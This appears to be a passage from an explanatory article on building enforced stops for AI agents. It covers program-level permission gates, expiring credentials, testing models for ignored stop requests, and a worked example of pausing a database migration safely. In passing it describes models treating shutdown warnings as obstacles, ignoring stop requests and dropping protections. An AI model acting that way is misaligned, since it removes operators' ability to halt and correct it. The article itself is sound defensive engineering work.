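The theory removes one way that interruptions can distort learning, but it assumes that the reward correctly describes the task and that the override works. It does not cover a language model that receives a task in words and treats a shutdown warning as an obstacle to finishing it. It also does not address what happens to half-finished work.

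### Building a stop that does not depend on the model

A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the program that runs the model sends the email. *The Law of Stop* (2026) applies the same point to shutdown. Because a model's output takes effect only when the program executes it, engineers can enforce a stop in the program, provided the agent cannot change the program and has no credentials that bypass it.

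Ma and colleagues tested a similar gate, which checks that the required protections are in place before each action. Agents lost protection 97 times in 288 planned runs without the gate and never in 576 with it. A working gate should produce that result, so the task completion rates are more informative. When the protective service failed and the gate only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When the gate also pointed to an approved alternative, the model safely completed 21 of 33.

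The gate that controls an agent's actions has to check permissions when the agent acts, because permissions can change during a pause. Such a check rejected every operation in 112 scripted cases that relied on outdated permission.

Credentials should also expire, in case the stop signal never arrives. When they expire, the agent should get a clear message that an operator has paused the work, since the PocketOS deletion followed a credential problem. The agent should also have no other credential to try.

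An agent needs new tests when its model changes, even if its instructions stay the same. The models in these studies behaved very differently, even when they came from the same company. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs in which Ma and colleagues made the protective service fail, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did not. Engineers can test a new model by replaying recordings of the old agent's work, inserting stop requests and disabling tools one at a time. As with a staged update, a small trial reliably reveals only frequent failures. Running 100 tests gives about a 95% chance of detecting a model that ignores 3% of stop requests, but only a 26% chance if it ignores 0.3%. The enforced stop therefore has to handle the failures that testing misses.

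### Pausing a database migration halfway

In this invented example, an agent is converting the prices of a million orders from dollars to cents, in batches of 10,000 that take six seconds each. After 4 minutes and 46 seconds, an engineer needs to pause it.

If the agent overwrites prices one at a time and the engineer kills it partway through, about 477,000 orders will be in cents and the rest in dollars. A $20 order now stored as 2,000 could cost a customer $2,000. If another agent later restarts the conversion from the beginning, it will convert that price again, to 200,000.

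A safer migration writes the cents to a new column and leaves the dollar values unchanged. Each batch is a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. The same transaction records the batch number as a checkpoint.

1. The engineer presses pause in the program that controls the agent. The program starts no new batches, whatever the model requests.
2. Batch 48 has two seconds left. The program allows up to five seconds for a batch to finish, so it lets this one complete. If the batch ran over, the database would undo it.
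3. The program withdraws the agent's permission to write and sends it a message explaining the pause.
4. The program compiles a handover record from the database: 48 batches finished, 480,000 orders converted, none half done, and the shop still using the dollar column. The agent can add notes, but the record does not depend on them.
5. The shop's software writes both columns whenever an order changes. Otherwise, if 2,000 orders changed during the pause, about 960 that the agent had already converted would be out of date.
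6. To resume, the engineer checks that the count is still correct, issues a new credential and gives a separate start command. The agent, or a different model, begins at batch 49.

If the agent is doing damage, the engineer should withdraw the credential and close the connection without waiting for the batch to finish. The database then undoes the incomplete batch, losing at most six seconds of work. This resembles a category 0 stop, while the normal pause resembles category 1. Running the whole migration as a single transaction would be a poor choice, because stopping it at this point would discard nearly five minutes of work, and undoing it could also take minutes.

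The connection might also fail just as batch 48 finishes, so the agent gets an error message even though the database has saved the changes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking whether an action has already succeeded before trying it again. Here the agent can check by reading the checkpoint, because the database saves it together with the batch.

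When all 100 batches are complete, a person compares the two columns and switches the shop to the new one. The old column should stay for several days, protected by a credential the agent does not have, in case the conversion was wrong.
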